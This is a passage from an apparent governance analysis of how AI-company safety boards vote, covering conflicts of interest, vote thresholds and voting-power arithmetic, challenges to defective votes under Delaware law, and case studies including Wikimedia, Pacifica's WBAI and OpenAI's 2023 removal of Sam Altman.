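Under section 144, a director has a conflict if they are a party to the deal, or have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The interest can be an expected gain or the avoidance of a loss, and the relationship can be a family, financial, professional or employment tie. In a lawsuit, a judge decides whether a director has a conflict.

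If a company's stock is listed and its board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, a court presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome this presumption. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains that it holds even if someone with an interest in the deal put the director on the board. The presumption could help Anthropic's directors once the company's stock is listed, but not the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which has no stock.

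These definitions help in assessing the accusations involving OpenAI's directors in 2023. That October, Helen Toner, a director, co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Toner later alleged that Altman lied to other directors in response, to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (2024). Critics also questioned the position of Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs Poe, a chatbot service that competed with some of OpenAI's products. D'Angelo kept his seat when Altman returned.

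The complaint about D'Angelo fits the definition of a conflict, because he had a business that might gain if OpenAI did badly, though this may not have affected his judgment about Altman. The complaint about Toner fits less well. Publishing an opinion gave her no evident financial benefit, and a safety board could hardly function if criticizing the company's safety record disqualified a director. Her colleagues could reasonably have asked whether the paper was wise, but that question concerns her conduct, not her right to vote. If both had stepped aside in November 2023, only two of the four directors who dismissed Altman could have voted, too few to carry a motion on a board of six.

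Someone has to settle claims that a director is conflicted before the board votes. Letting each director decide for themselves is quick but fails when a director is stubborn or mistaken. The chair could decide instead, but the chair may be the one with the conflict, as could have happened under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, which had the chief executive preside. The other directors are a better choice, but the procedure needs care. Suppose Boyd claims that Cole, Diaz and Ekong are all conflicted, and Larch's policy lets only the directors who are not accused decide. If a single motion covers all three, Ames and Boyd will decide whether the other three may vote on Ames's job.

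Larch can prevent this by considering each accused director separately and keeping Ames out of every vote. Boyd, Diaz and Ekong would then vote on Cole, who would probably stay by two votes to one. An outside lawyer chosen in advance could advise them. Yearly declarations of interests would make it harder for anyone to claim a conflict at the meeting just because it suits them.

The policy should also let a director accused of having a personal stake keep voting until the other directors decide that director must step aside, so that an accusation alone cannot stop the board from acting. The minutes can record whether the motion would have passed without the disputed vote. If it would have, a later challenge to that vote is much less likely to undo the decision.

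## Vote thresholds, ties and pivotal votes

A rule that requires "a majority" or "two-thirds" to pass a motion is incomplete until it specifies whether that means a share of the directors present, of all current directors, or of all board seats, including empty ones.

### Choosing the denominator

Delaware's default rule bases the vote threshold on the number of directors present. If a company's own rule bases it on all directors in office instead, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If the rule uses all authorized seats, a vacancy also has that effect.

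A rule can also count only a subgroup, such as the disinterested directors in section 144 or nonemployee directors. In the bylaws of the Pacifica Foundation, a US radio nonprofit, *Article Five, Board of Directors of the Foundation, Section 7* lets two-thirds of all directors, excluding the one facing removal, remove a director for certain conduct.

Suppose a safety board has nine authorized seats and seven directors. Two directors, the chief executive and the chief scientist, are employees. Five directors attend a meeting on whether to halt a release, and the two who are absent are nonemployees. The chief scientist and three nonemployee directors vote to halt it, and the chief executive votes against.

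| The rule requires | Number counted | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of directors present | 5 | 3 | 4 | Passes |
| A majority of directors in office | 7 | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| A majority of authorized seats | 9 | 5 | 4 | Fails |
| A majority of nonemployee directors in office | 5 | 3 | 3 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of nonemployee directors in office | 5 | 4 | 3 | Fails |

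Unclear wording can lead to a lawsuit. In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), a Delaware company told its stockholders that an amendment concerning its authorized shares would pass if votes for it outnumbered votes against. A stockholder argued that the certificate required a majority of all outstanding shares, which would make every unvoted share count against the amendment. A safety board can avoid such a dispute by writing "two-thirds of the nonemployee directors then in office" instead of "two-thirds of the board".

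### Two-thirds of a small group

Directors cast whole votes, so a two-thirds threshold has to be rounded up to a whole number. A group of k directors needs ⌈2k/3⌉ votes to pass a motion, and ⌊k/3⌋ + 1 directors can block it by withholding theirs, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The table also shows how much harder it is to pass a motion under a two-thirds rule. It gives the share of possible combinations of yes and no votes that pass a motion, which *Voting in the European Union* calls the Coleman index. Six directors can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. At least four of them vote yes in 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 of those, or 34%.

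| Directors in the group | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Directors who can block two-thirds | Combinations that pass by majority | Combinations that pass by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 19% |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 34% | 34% |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 23% |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 36% | 14% |

With six directors, the two-thirds rule requires four votes, the same as a simple majority. The two thresholds are also equal in groups of two, three and four.

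In a group of six, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both take four votes, but the thresholds differ once the group gains or loses a member. Suppose four of the six directors want to dismiss the chief executive. If one of the four resigns, the remaining three are a majority of five but one vote short of two-thirds. If instead a seventh director joins and opposes the dismissal, the four are still a majority but one vote short of two-thirds. An organization that requires a two-thirds vote to dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI has since October 2025, therefore needs to watch the size of the group that votes.

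### How often one vote decides

A vote is pivotal if casting it the other way would change the result. A member's Banzhaf measure is the share of all combinations of the other members' votes in which that member is pivotal. With n voters, the other n − 1 can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is the denominator of that share (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022, *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*). The measure is named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose had already defined it in 1946.

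On a board of seven with one vote each, a motion needs four votes to pass. The six directors other than any given director can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. That director is pivotal only if exactly three of the six vote yes, because the director's own vote then decides whether the motion passes. There are 20 ways to choose three people from six, so each director is pivotal in 20 of the 64 cases, or about 31%.

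Suppose one seat is vacant and the chief executive both votes and breaks ties, as on Anthropic's board in October 2026. The other five directors can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways.

| Yes votes among the other five | Number of ways | Chief executive votes yes | Chief executive votes no | Is the chief executive pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails | No |
| 1 | 5 | Fails | Fails | No |
| 2 | 10 | Tied 3–3, passes | Fails | Yes |
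| 3 | 10 | Passes | Tied 3–3, fails | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Passes | Passes | No |
| 5 | 1 | Passes | Passes | No |

The chief executive is pivotal in 10 + 10 = 20 of the 32 ways, or 62.5%.

For any other director, the remaining voters are the chief executive and four colleagues, who can also vote in 32 ways. If the chief executive votes yes, the director is pivotal when exactly one colleague also votes yes, because the director's yes vote would create a tie that the chief executive will break in favour. If the chief executive votes no, the director is pivotal when exactly three colleagues vote yes, because the motion then needs a fourth yes vote to avoid a tie. Each case can happen in four ways, so the director is pivotal in 8 of the 32 combinations, or 25%.

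Without the tie-break, each of the six directors would be pivotal in 10 of the 32 ways the other five can vote, or 31%, the same share as on the full board. The tie-break doubles the chief executive's share and cuts each other director's by a fifth.

In effect, the chief executive has two votes out of seven but is pivotal two and a half times as often as a colleague. The other classic measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, gives the same ratio. If the members vote yes one after another, a member's index is the share of possible orders in which that member's vote secures the motion. It is 1/3 for the chief executive and 2/15 for each of the others.

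These figures don't distinguish between blocking a motion and passing one. Under Delaware's default rule a tied motion fails, so a chief executive with the support of half the board can survive a dismissal vote without a tie-break. The tie-break matters more when the chief executive's side wants to pass a motion, such as one to approve a release. Under the Delaware Code, any extra votes a company's certificate gives a director also count in committees the director sits on, unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise.

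### Blocs and vetoes

The Banzhaf measure treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. As Abizadeh and Vetta explain, this assumes that members vote independently and are as likely to vote yes as no. The assumption is useful for comparing rules before anyone knows who will sit on the board or what it will discuss. But real directors have employers, friends and settled opinions, and some nearly always vote together.

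Suppose three directors on a board of seven always vote as a bloc. The other four can vote in 16 ways, and the bloc decides the result in 14 of them (87.5%), all except the two in which the four are unanimous. Each of the four is pivotal in only 2 of the 16 combinations of votes by the bloc and the other three, or 12.5%, down from 31% when all seven vote independently. If one of the four joins the bloc, the bloc has a majority and the remaining three are never pivotal.

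Researchers have adapted the measures to allow for alliances. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) sorts voters into groups before calculating their power. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, weight each combination of voters by its plausibility, so an alliance that would never form can get zero weight. They mention corporate boards, where shareholders with conflicting business interests may be unable to vote together. But someone has to choose the weights, and on a board of six or seven it is usually easier to list the directors and consider how each is likely to vote.

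If a motion needs four votes on a board of six and two directors are certain to oppose it, the other four must all vote yes, so each of them has a veto. On a motion to dismiss the chief executive, the two opponents might be the chief executive and a close ally.

The Banzhaf measure is a poor guide when two of the six directors are certain to oppose the motion. If the other four are equally likely to vote either way, each is pivotal in only one of the eight ways the other three can vote, when they all vote yes. That is 12.5%, compared with 31% if all six were undecided. The figure falls because the motion is much harder to pass, even though each of the four has become more important to its supporters. All four must now vote yes, whereas with six undecided directors, 22 combinations of votes pass the motion and any one director's vote is essential in only 10 of them.

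Abizadeh and Vetta also found that the measure handles vetoes badly. They tested it against five conditions that a reasonable measure should meet when some voters have a veto, and it failed four. They prefer their own measure, which gives voters partial credit for helping to produce a result even when no single vote was decisive.

### Contests over seats

When a motion needs all four of its possible supporters, its opponents have to change only one vote. They can persuade one of the four, replace one when a term ends, or claim that one has a conflict of interest. If that director is recused, the motion fails if the rule counts all six directors, but not if it counts only those present and the recused director leaves the room.

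The supporters can also try to change who sits on the board. If someone undecided replaces one of the two certain opponents, there are five possible yes votes, and the motion can pass without one of them. So both sides have a reason to fight over appointments long before anyone proposes a dismissal, and the side that benefits from a vacancy has a reason to leave it open.

### The removal of James Heilman

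The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, had ten trustees in December 2015. Under its bylaws, the volunteer community selected three by vote, affiliated organizations selected two, the board itself chose up to four, and Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, had one seat. James Heilman held one of the three community seats.

On December 28, Heilman announced that the board had removed him. The Signpost's *The crisis at New Montgomery Street* (2016) reported that eight trustees voted for the removal and two voted against it, Heilman and Dariusz Jemielniak, who also held a community seat. Wales said the removal was "for cause". Heilman wrote that his colleagues had accused him of releasing private board information, but that he had only pushed for more openness. In an earlier letter to the board, he had admitted acting "out of process" and asked for a second chance.

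Under the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bylaws*, an ordinary decision needed a majority of the trustees present. The quorum was six, so four votes could be enough, even to dismiss the executive director. Removing a trustee, with or without cause, required a majority of all trustees in office, which meant six of the ten.

The removal bylaw also referred to the procedures in Florida's nonprofit law. Florida Statutes' *Removal of directors* (2014) required the votes of two-thirds of the directors in office, or seven of Wikimedia's ten, to remove a board-appointed director without cause. Tax-exempt organizations could set their own procedure instead, so whether Wikimedia's threshold was six or seven is debatable, but eight votes were enough under either.

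The board's power to remove a trustee whom the community had chosen is less obvious. Under the Florida procedures, if a class, chapter or similar unit elects a director, only the members of that unit can remove the director. But the Wikimedia Foundation had no members, and its bylaws required the board to "approve" the candidates who received the most votes. Legally, then, the board had probably appointed Heilman and could remove him. The Signpost (2025) still describes the community's votes as officially non-binding recommendations.

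Heilman would have kept his seat if removal had required the consent of a majority of the trustees in community seats, because two of those three opposed it. Pete Forsyth, who had briefly been a candidate for the board, complained in The Signpost's *WMF Board dismisses community-elected trustee* (2015) that eight trustees had overruled several hundred volunteers.

Eight votes might not have been enough if the notice was defective. The bylaws required two days' written notice of a special meeting and its purposes, and the Florida procedures required the notice to name the director concerned. The Signpost reported at the time that it was unclear whether Heilman had known about the vote beforehand.

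On January 6, 2016, the Wikimedia Foundation's board unanimously approved Arnnon Geshuri, one of two new trustees filling seats whose terms had ended. While working at Google, Geshuri had helped enforce an illegal agreement among technology companies not to recruit one another's staff. Fortune (2016) reported that members of the Wikipedia community questioned his integrity and held a vote of no confidence, but the vote did not bind the board.

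Another dispute arose in 2025 when two candidates were removed from a board election without explanation, according to The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025). If a board keeps a candidate out, it doesn't have to remove that person as a trustee later, and no member has to defend a recorded vote against a colleague.

### The case for and against supermajorities

Heilman's opponents would have won under a two-thirds or even a three-quarters rule. On a board of ten, two-thirds means seven votes, so a director facing removal needs three allies to survive, and Heilman had one. A supermajority rule does little for a lone dissenter, though it protects a sizeable minority. A better protection for a single safety-minded director is a rule that only the group that chose the director can remove them, or one that requires cause and a review of the facts.

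Supermajority requirements make decisions more stable. On a board of seven that decides by simple majority, one director who changes sides can reverse a four-to-three vote to dismiss the chief executive. If dismissal and reinstatement each require five votes, at least three directors who voted for dismissal must change sides to bring the chief executive back. A board that is likely to face pressure from employees and investors within hours has good reason to want that margin.

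A supermajority rule can also stop a small faction from taking advantage of poor attendance, provided the threshold is a share of all directors in office rather than of those present. If five directors on a nine-member board attend a meeting, two-thirds of those present is four votes, while two-thirds of those in office is six.

The main objection to requiring a two-thirds vote to dismiss a chief executive is that it entrenches the people it protects, who are also the best placed to keep the rule. On a board of seven, a chief executive who can vote needs three allies to defeat a dismissal under simple majority, but only two under a two-thirds rule. A chief executive with some influence over appointments may not find it hard to get two allies appointed.

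*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for simple majority. It examines which voting rules would survive if a group used each rule to decide whether to replace that rule. If members expect their future opinions to be independent and equally likely to favour change, only simple majority survives, because it satisfies the most voters on every question. The argument is weaker for a safety board, where people who want a supermajority often worry about a bloc whose members do not form their opinions independently.

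Supermajority rules also reduce the influence of independent members. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a polarized legislature in which independents can decide the outcome under simple majority, while approval under a two-thirds rule depends on broad coalitions. An independent director between two camps on a safety board would lose influence in much the same way, because winning that director's vote would no longer be enough for approval.

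A supermajority requirement favours whatever happens if the motion fails, so it matters which decisions need one. On a board of seven, three directors can defeat any motion that needs two-thirds, which lets them keep a release going if the rule applies to halting it, or block the release if the rule applies to approving it. A board meant to be cautious should therefore require a supermajority to approve risky steps and a simple majority to stop them.

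The rule for changing a vote threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. If dismissing the chief executive requires five of the seven directors' votes but amending the bylaws requires only four, four directors can lower the dismissal threshold to four and dismiss the chief executive at the same meeting.

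## Challenging and repairing a defective vote

A board's decision can survive a breach of the rules on notice, quorum, recusal or voting. The people who could object may wait too long or go along with the result, or the board may repair the mistake. Whether a court considers the decision void or voidable largely determines which of these can save it.

### Why the label matters

A void decision never had legal effect. Under judge-made law, neither delay nor a later vote can save it, although sections 204 and 205 of the Delaware Code can now rescue some void acts. A voidable decision is "provisionally effective" until a court sets it aside, as Laster (2026) wrote in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*

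If a safety committee halts a release at a meeting with defective notice, the halt may be void or voidable. Management must obey a voidable halt until a court rules otherwise, but if the halt is void, management could release the model and argue later that there was nothing to obey. A void decision can also undermine later ones. For example, if the election of three directors was void, every decision that depended on their votes is open to question.

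The defences of laches and acquiescence are available only when a decision is voidable. Laches applies when the challenger waits unreasonably long to sue, and acquiescence applies when the challenger behaves as though the decision were valid. When Eldon Klaassen, Allegro's dismissed chief executive, sued, the trial court found that both defences applied, and the Delaware Supreme Court relied on acquiescence alone.

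In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, Jacobs (2014) set out the test for acquiescence. People acquiesce in a decision if they know their rights and the material facts and then stay inactive for a considerable time, freely do something that amounts to recognizing the decision, or lead the other side to believe they have approved it. They don't have to intend to approve it. After his removal, Klaassen negotiated a consulting job under his successor and told a fellow director that he would hold the successor accountable for results. He was openly unhappy, but the court saw no clear sign that he was contesting the removal.

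A dismissed chief executive who may want to sue should therefore object in writing at once and be wary of helping with the handover. The board should keep a record of any help the executive gives.

### Which defects make a decision void

For decades, Delaware courts followed *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979) in distinguishing voidable acts from void ones. An act was voidable if it might have been in the company's interest but exceeded management's authority. It was void if it was fraudulent, if it wasted or gave away the company's assets, or if it exceeded the company's own powers. Judges also treated acts that breached the corporation statute as void. As recently as August 2024, *TS Falcon I, LLC v. Golden Mountain Financial Holdings Corp* (Will, 2024) applied that rule to a board election.

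The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the rule on January 20, 2026, in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. An agreement required the board to get approval from entities controlled by the bank's founder before taking eighteen kinds of action. A stockholder argued that this illegally took power away from the board. The court left that question open and asked whether the stockholder had shown that the company had "no lawful means" of reaching the same arrangement. Since the certificate of incorporation could have contained the same terms, the agreement was at most voidable, and laches barred the lawsuit. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, stress that the method the company chose does not determine whether the agreement was void or voidable.

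The justices took this approach from *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), in which a company elected directors at a special meeting on two days' notice, although its bylaws required ten. The company could have given ten days' notice, so the election was only voidable.

| Defect | Case | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a director about a meeting | *Klaassen* (2014) | Voidable |
| A misleading agenda for a special meeting | *Altumind* (2025) | Voidable |
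| Less notice than the bylaws require | *Nevins* (2005) | Voidable |
| No notice to one director of a special meeting | *Moore* (1998) | A later vote could not ratify the decision |
| Breach of the corporation statute | *TS Falcon* (2024) | Void |
| Breach of the statute, where a lawful route to the same result existed | *Moelis* (2026) | Voidable |
| Fraud, waste, or an act beyond the company's powers | *Michelson* (1979) | Void |

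The decisions on notice conflict. Laster's *Klaassen* trial opinion suggested that breaking a notice bylaw makes a board's act void, but in 2026 he wrote that defective notice can only make an act voidable, because people can waive their right to notice. *Moore* is hard to reconcile with this newer view. The board in that case left out one director, then met again with that director present and tried to ratify its earlier vote. The Court of Chancery held that it could not. Under *Moelis*, a court would probably ask whether the board could have made the same decision by inviting everyone, and it could have.

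A missing quorum is harder to classify as void or voidable. A company can lawfully issue shares or dismiss an officer when enough directors attend, which suggests that doing so without a quorum is voidable. But *Moelis* concerned a contract, and how widely it applies is still unsettled. According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive* (2026), Laster expects the decision's effect to be less predictable in disputes about the board's authority under section 141(a) than elsewhere.

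Whether a defective vote is void or voidable matters less when someone objects promptly. The removals of Rajesh Mudili and Alireza Naderi at Altumind were only voidable, but the two contested them within weeks and kept their posts.

### Section 225: asking a court who is in charge

Stockholders, directors and ousted officers can bring a section 225 action, a fast lawsuit meant to keep a company running while rivals argue over who holds its offices. The court can order an election if no valid one has taken place, according to the section's text as published by Counsel Stack.

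The court decides little else. In the Altumind case, Will declined to consider whether Indian law allowed some of the directors to own their stock. In *TS Falcon*, she refused to order the company to hand over a full list of stockholders, because the list had no bearing on who its directors were.

Whoever asks a court to rule on a vote must prove their case, and that may be the board majority. Altumind's board majority sent Bank of America the resolutions removing Mudili, who controlled the company's account. The next day, Mudili's lawyer told the bank that the resolutions were defective. According to the majority, the bank would then transfer control of the account only if Mudili agreed, and he refused. The majority had to sue to make the vote effective, and they lost.

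Even these fast cases take months.

| Case | Filed | Trial court's ruling | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Klaassen* | June 5, 2013 | October 11, 2013 | 128 |
| *TS Falcon* | December 13, 2023 | August 27, 2024 | 258 |
| *Altumind* | June 3, 2025 | October 21, 2025 | 140 |

The trial in *Altumind* took half a day and had no live witnesses. Klaassen's expedited appeal still took until March 14, 2014, nine months after he sued.

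Meanwhile, the court can issue a status quo order, which usually leaves the people running the company in place but limits them to ordinary business. The court issued one in Klaassen's case and kept part of it in force during his appeal. A board is therefore better placed if it has installed a new chief executive before the lawsuit begins than if the old one still controls the accounts and staff. But the order may also restrict the new chief executive, and at an AI company the two sides could easily disagree about whether releasing a powerful model is ordinary business.

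### Voting again and ratifying

The simplest repair is to give proper notice and hold the vote again. The new decision takes effect from the date of the new vote, so it does not settle who was in charge before then. The board should also reconsider the question at the new meeting instead of reissuing the old result. In April 2025, Altumind's majority drew up resolutions restating their March decision but did not give them to Mudili or Naderi. Will held that these resolutions did not repair the March decision.

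Section 204 lets a board repair a decision retroactively. The directors pass a resolution that identifies the original act, its date and what was wrong with it. The stockholders must also approve if the act needed their vote. Under section 205, the Court of Chancery can itself validate an act. Both sections apply to void acts as well as voidable ones, provided the act was within the company's power and the defect lay in how the company authorized it.

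In deciding whether to validate an act, the court considers whether the people who approved it believed they were following the rules, whether the company and others have since relied on it, and who would be harmed by validating it or by refusing. It can also weigh any other factor it considers just.

In *TS Falcon*, Falcon owned 35% of a holding company and had an option to raise its stake to 44.9%. On October 26, 2023, it gave notice that it would use the option. Three days later, four directors set October 25 as the record date, which determines who can vote at a stockholders' meeting. The statute forbids a record date earlier than the decision that sets it. Stockholders elected new directors at the meeting on December 6, and Falcon sued a week later.

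The directors admitted the breach, and one of them asked the court to validate the election. They said they had wanted to avoid confusion over Falcon's votes. Will refused because she found that they had deliberately broken a clear rule to stop a large stockholder from gaining votes. She wrote that section 205 "is not an equitable eraser for purposeful violations of clear statutes". The previous directors returned to office.

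She contrasted the case with Lordstown Motors, which had amended its certificate based on a widely shared reading of the document. The company had relied on the amendments to issue billions of shares, and investors had traded those shares for two years before the court validated the amendments.

A safety board that miscounted its notice period by a day could make a reasonable case for validation, but directors who deliberately did not invite the chief executive would have a poor one. Sections 204 and 205 also require an act to repair, so a board cannot use them to validate a motion it never passed. If a conflicted director's vote defeated a motion to halt a release, for example, the other directors could not use these sections to treat the motion as passed.

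### Who can sue over a charity

In a Delaware nonstock corporation, members and directors can bring a section 225 action. The attorney general can also sue over a charity, as in *Oberly v. Kirby*. That power gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California leverage to obtain commitments from OpenAI. Donors, customers and the general public usually cannot sue, even if the decision affects them.

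Few people can challenge a vote when the directors are also the only members, as under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws. Once the rival directors have settled their dispute, the attorney general may be the only remaining challenger. A company with stockholders has many more potential challengers. For example, any Anthropic stockholder could ask the court whether a director's removal was valid.

The Pacifica Foundation, a charity that owns five US radio stations, has a large membership that includes listeners who contribute and people who make its programmes. In 2016 it refused to recognize an election of delegates at WBAI, its New York station, for lack of a quorum. One of the people elected sued, according to a decision published by the New York courts. Three years later, WBAI was the subject of a much larger dispute.

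### The fight over WBAI

On October 7, 2019, Pacifica's interim executive director, John Vernile, closed WBAI's local operations, dismissed the staff and replaced their programmes with a feed from California. He blamed a "spiraling cash flow crisis", according to Current's *Battle to regain control of Pacifica’s WBAI continues in court*. The station's supporters thought he wanted to silence its radical hosts.

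A group that included members, producers and two of Pacifica's directors, Alex Steinberg and James Sagurton, sued in New York. They won a temporary restraining order the same day, but on October 10 an appeals judge narrowed it to require only that the staff remain employed.

Pacifica's 22 directors then met by conference call to decide whether to approve the closure. The foundation's lawyer advised that the directors from WBAI had a conflict of interest, and that Steinberg and Sagurton had a second one because they had joined the lawsuit. The two withdrew from the lawsuit so that they could vote. The acting chair, Sabrina Jacobs, muted them anyway, along with three other directors. Without those five, the board approved the closure by 9 votes to 7.

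| Meeting | Decision | Objection | Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 12 | Approved the closure, 9–7 | The chair had muted five directors | Set aside |
| October 13 | Reversed the closure and removed Vernile, 12–0 | Directors had one day's notice | Not a valid meeting |
| October 20 | Ratified the October 13 decision, with 12 directors present | Directors allegedly had too little notice and detail | Valid |

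The nine directors who supported Vernile did not take part on October 13, but the other twelve were enough for a quorum. Someone played loud music into the conference line, and the station's supporters suspected sabotage. Vernile ignored the vote on October 20.

Justice Melissa Crane of the New York Supreme Court decided *In the Matter of WBAI* (2019) on November 6. She considered only which vote counted, not whether closing the station was wise. Pacifica's bylaws defined a conflict as a financial or business interest, so joining a lawsuit against the closure did not qualify. Crane observed that a difference of opinion "is the very reason for a vote". The bylaws also required a majority of the disinterested directors to decide whether a colleague had a conflict, but the acting chair had decided alone.

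She did find that one of the muted directors, a WBAI employee, had a conflict because he stood to lose his job. If the acting chair had muted only him, the closure would have failed by 11 votes to 9.

Pacifica's lawyer also challenged the October 20 meeting. The bylaws required seven days' notice, and Steinberg had sent it on October 13. Citing California's rules for court proceedings, the lawyer argued that the first day did not count. Crane replied that this would turn seven days into eight. Pacifica also complained that the directors had received the details of the motion only on the day of the meeting, but Crane did not want to "elevate form over substance", since everyone had received notice and could have taken part.

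Will was much stricter about the agenda at Altumind. One difference is that Vernile's supporters could hardly have been surprised, because the same twelve directors had passed the same measures a week earlier.

In a preliminary ruling, Crane found that the station's supporters were likely to win, and she restored the original restraining order. McGoldrick (2019) reported in *‘A victory for free speech’* that WBAI regained local control exactly one month after the shutdown.

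### Losing control in the meantime

The directors who opposed the closure had a majority throughout, but for a month they could not get WBAI's programmes back on the air. Pacifica had the case moved to a federal court, which temporarily barred those directors from carrying out the October 13 decisions. The federal judge then concluded that he had no jurisdiction and sent the case back. He told both sides that in this case "justice delayed is justice denied" and urged them to settle.

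The closure had interrupted a fund drive that brought in at least $24,000 in its first week. Crane worried that listeners would go elsewhere and that the minority's position would become more entrenched. After she ruled, the supporters' lawyer asked for an order naming Pacifica's engineers, saying he had heard that the one who controlled the broadcast switch did not think he had to obey a state judge.

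A safety board could lose a lot during a month-long dispute over a defective vote. If the board votes to halt a release but the vote is defective and management goes ahead, a court cannot undo what users have learned from the model or recover weights that others have copied. If the board dismisses a chief executive and the vote is in doubt, employees and investors may take sides long before a judge rules. The board needs to ask for a temporary order on the first day, and it needs staff who will carry out its decisions while the case is pending.

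It should also call a second meeting in case the first does not count, as Steinberg did. On October 13, the day his side won 12–0, he called another meeting with a week's notice. That precaution decided the case. At the final hearing, Crane recalled telling the lawyers that Vernile's decision would stand if neither of the later meetings was valid. A safety board can call a second vote without conceding that the first was defective. The main risk is that its opponents can use the notice period to change one director's mind.

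## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI announced that its board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he had the job back five days later. No court has ruled on whether the dismissal was valid, and most of the sworn evidence about it comes from a lawsuit over a different issue.

### The lawsuit behind the evidence

Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. A magistrate judge ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant, so lawyers questioned the former directors about them. The jury in Oakland, California, heard the resulting testimony in the spring of 2026.

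On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had brought both his claims too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

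Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). But the verdict doesn't settle whether the board validly dismissed Altman in 2023, because neither claim required the jury to decide that.

The witnesses testified under oath, but long after the events, and several had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, still had a financial interest in the company when he gave his deposition on October 1, 2025, and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

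### From nine directors to six

OpenAI's nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left. Three of the remaining six worked for the company: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not.

Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* posted on LessWrong, but had not planned it, because it "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and departures from the board produced that majority.

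Altman's side had also considered changing the board's membership. Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least recusing him from some matters, after D'Angelo's company Quora launched a competing chatbot in February 2023. He had also supported removing Toner, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Sutskever said he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman after she published an article praising Anthropic, and that he had backed the idea at least once.

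The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted that week, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Gwern also thought the directors had been unable to agree on anyone to fill the empty seats because they understood this.

The argument depends on Sutskever's vote. The table is based on three assumptions: everyone attends, a motion needs a majority of those present, and the directors who left early in 2023 would not have supported dismissal.

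| Situation | Directors | Votes needed | Votes for dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the departures | 9 | 5 | 4 | Altman stays |
| After the departures | 6 | 4 | 4 | Altman is out |
| Sutskever sides with Altman | 6 | 4 | 3 | Altman stays, but neither side can fill a seat |
| Sutskever sides with Altman and Toner has left | 5 | 3 | 2 | Altman stays, and his side can fill seats |

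Pushing Toner out would not have been easy. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, removing a director took four of the six votes, so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have needed one more unless Toner agreed to resign. Still, the three outside directors had reason to think their chance to act might not last.

### Four directors prepare in private

According to the trial blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then talked with all three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

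Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He withheld it from Altman because he believed Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

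The outside directors also had complaints. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed. According to Fortune (2026), she attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single act. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. Because a nonprofit board relies on the chief executive for most of its information, such doubts are a serious problem. Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

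The memo was weakly sourced. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. It repeated a story about Altman's previous job that Murati attributed to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's career. The memo suggested other employees the directors might interview, but Sutskever could not recall the directors discussing this. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

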